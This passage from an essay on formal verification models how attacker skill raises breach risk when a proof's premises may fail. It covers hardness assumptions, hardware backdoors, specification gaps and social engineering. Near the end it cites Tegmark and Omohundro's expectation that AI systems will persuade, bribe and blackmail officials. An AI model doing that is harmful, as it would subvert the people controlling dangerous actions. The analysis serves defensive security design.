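The last factor is her chance of success if there is a gap. Suppose the designer sees a 1% chance that the hardness assumption fails, a 5% chance that the specification allows something harmful, and a 10% chance that the hardware does something important that the model leaves out. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all the premises hold is

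0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.846

so the chance that at least one is false is about 15.4%. The risk then depends on the attacker as follows:

| Chance that the attacker finds and uses a gap | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 15.4% |

An attacker who improves from the first row to the last becomes a hundred times more likely to succeed. Further skill does not help her, because the remaining 84.6% of cases have no gap to find.

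The designer can lower the ceiling by reducing doubt about the premises, and the hardware is a better place to start than the hardness assumption. Reducing the doubt about the hardware from 10% to 1% lowers the ceiling to 6.9%, while removing all doubt about the hardness assumption lowers it only to 14.5%.

If a system without a proof has survived 1,000 attacks by different people of similar ability, we can be 95% confident that such an attacker succeeds less than 0.3% of the time. This is much lower than 15.4%, but it applies only to attackers like those thousand. If they all missed the same flaw, a better attacker might exploit it every time. The failed attacks give no upper limit on the chance that such a flaw exists, and experience suggests that for a large program this chance is close to 100%.

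The 15.4% isn't a measurement either. Nobody knows the true chance that a specification is wrong, and the defects testers have found in verified software don't establish it. The proof provides a list of separate questions for cryptanalysts, hardware testers and people who read specifications.

### Testing the assumptions

Whether the three doubts are independent matters little here. The chance that at least one premise is false is at least 10%, the largest single doubt, and at most 16%, the sum of all three, so the ceiling lies in that range.

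More seriously, the model treats the premises as settled before the attacker arrives, but she may be able to make one false. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a demonstration in which researchers hid a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges it, and eventually the charge opens a backdoor. An attacker who can reach the chip's designers or the factory can therefore raise the 10%.

Hardness assumptions pose a different problem because a fast attack may exist that nobody can find, as with SHA-256 collisions. The 1% must therefore mean the chance that somebody can find one, which grows with skill. If a much better mathematician raises it to 20%, the ceiling rises from 15.4% to about 32%. The risk stops rising with skill only when the attacker can't influence the premises and their truth doesn't depend on what she can discover.

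The list of premises may also be incomplete. A designer in 2021 who never thought of power consumption would have left it out, and the calculated ceiling would have been too low. Designers can allow for such omissions by adding a premise that the list is complete and assigning it a generous doubt. With 20% doubt for that premise, the ceiling becomes about 32% again.

### "Possibly perfect" software

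Littlewood and Rushby, who study the reliability of critical software, developed a similar idea for accidents. They call a program "possibly perfect" if there is a real chance that it will never fail. Formal verification is one way to justify believing that this chance is high.

The probability that a program is perfect differs from a failure rate. A program that fails at random on one request in a million will almost certainly fail at least once in ten million requests. If another program has an 85% chance of being perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 15%, however many requests it receives.

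In a 2012 paper, they considered safety systems with two channels, such as two programs that can each shut down a reactor. The reactor is in danger only if both fail. Engineers can't simply multiply the two failure rates, because situations that are difficult for one program tend to be difficult for the other. But if channel B is possibly perfect, then for given values of the two probabilities on the right,

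P(both fail on a random request) ≤ P(A fails on a random request) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 10,000 requests and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given request is at most one in a million.

An attacker chooses her requests. If she can always find one that defeats A, the first factor becomes 1 and the limit rises to 1%, the chance that B is imperfect. The risk levels off for the same reason as in the simple model.

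Independence matters much more for systems like this, which are safe as long as either part works. If each part has a 10% chance of containing a fatal gap, the chance that both do is 1% if the gaps are independent and 10% if they always occur together. A mistake in the requirements they share could defeat both parts.

### What skill can still buy

An attacker facing a proved system can look for a new algorithm, an unmodelled physical effect, a gap in the specification, or a route around the proved part, and a different kind of ability helps with each.

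Finding a better algorithm depends most directly on the attacker's intelligence. The attacker can search for one without touching the victim's system or risking detection, and success may expose every user of a scheme at once. The 2026 results on HAWK suggest that AI has already made this search easier. A better algorithm doesn't weaken proofs that don't rely on a hardness assumption, such as those for seL4 and the one-time pad.

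Finding unmodelled physical effects takes experiments as well as thought. An attacker can't deduce how a prefetcher behaves from the published manual, but she can buy the same processor and measure it for as long as she likes. To use what she learns, she usually has to run code on the victim's machine, exchange messages with it or get physically close to it. A designer can therefore reduce the risk by limiting access, even before anyone has identified the effect.

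Finding a gap in a specification takes careful reading. Specifications are often public, and an AI can compare thousands of them with the programs they describe. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. Defenders probably have the advantage, because they can run the same search before release, except when the specification accurately describes a goal that turns out to be the wrong one.

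The easiest attacks often go around the proof, for example through code that nobody has proved. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the work of verification grows with the square of a program's length. seL4 has 10,000 lines and took 20 person-years to verify, so by that estimate a program ten times as long would take 2,000 person-years, and Linux, with 40 million lines, would take 320 million. In the same analysis, the most plausible outcome is that AI will make the work three to ten times faster over the next few years. Anthropic's proofs suggest that this is too low for simple properties, but even then, an attacker who can't crash a verified library can still attack the browser that uses it.

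An attacker can also steal a key or persuade someone to hand it over. A proof that only the holder of a key can read a message does not protect against someone who copies the key from a careless employee's laptop. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of giving a password to a convincing caller, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If a more persuasive caller raises each employee's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one gives it up is over 99.99%. A ceiling of 15% on the software gives little protection to an organisation that one password can compromise.

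Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to persuade, bribe and blackmail people, so they would rather have secure hardware enforce the rules for dangerous actions such as launching a nuclear weapon. A deceived official could then do less damage. But people still have to write and update the rules, perhaps by a vote, and an attacker can try to deceive the voters. Requiring two officials to approve each change would reduce a 1% chance of a mistake to 0.01% if their mistakes were independent, but the same convincing story may fool them both.
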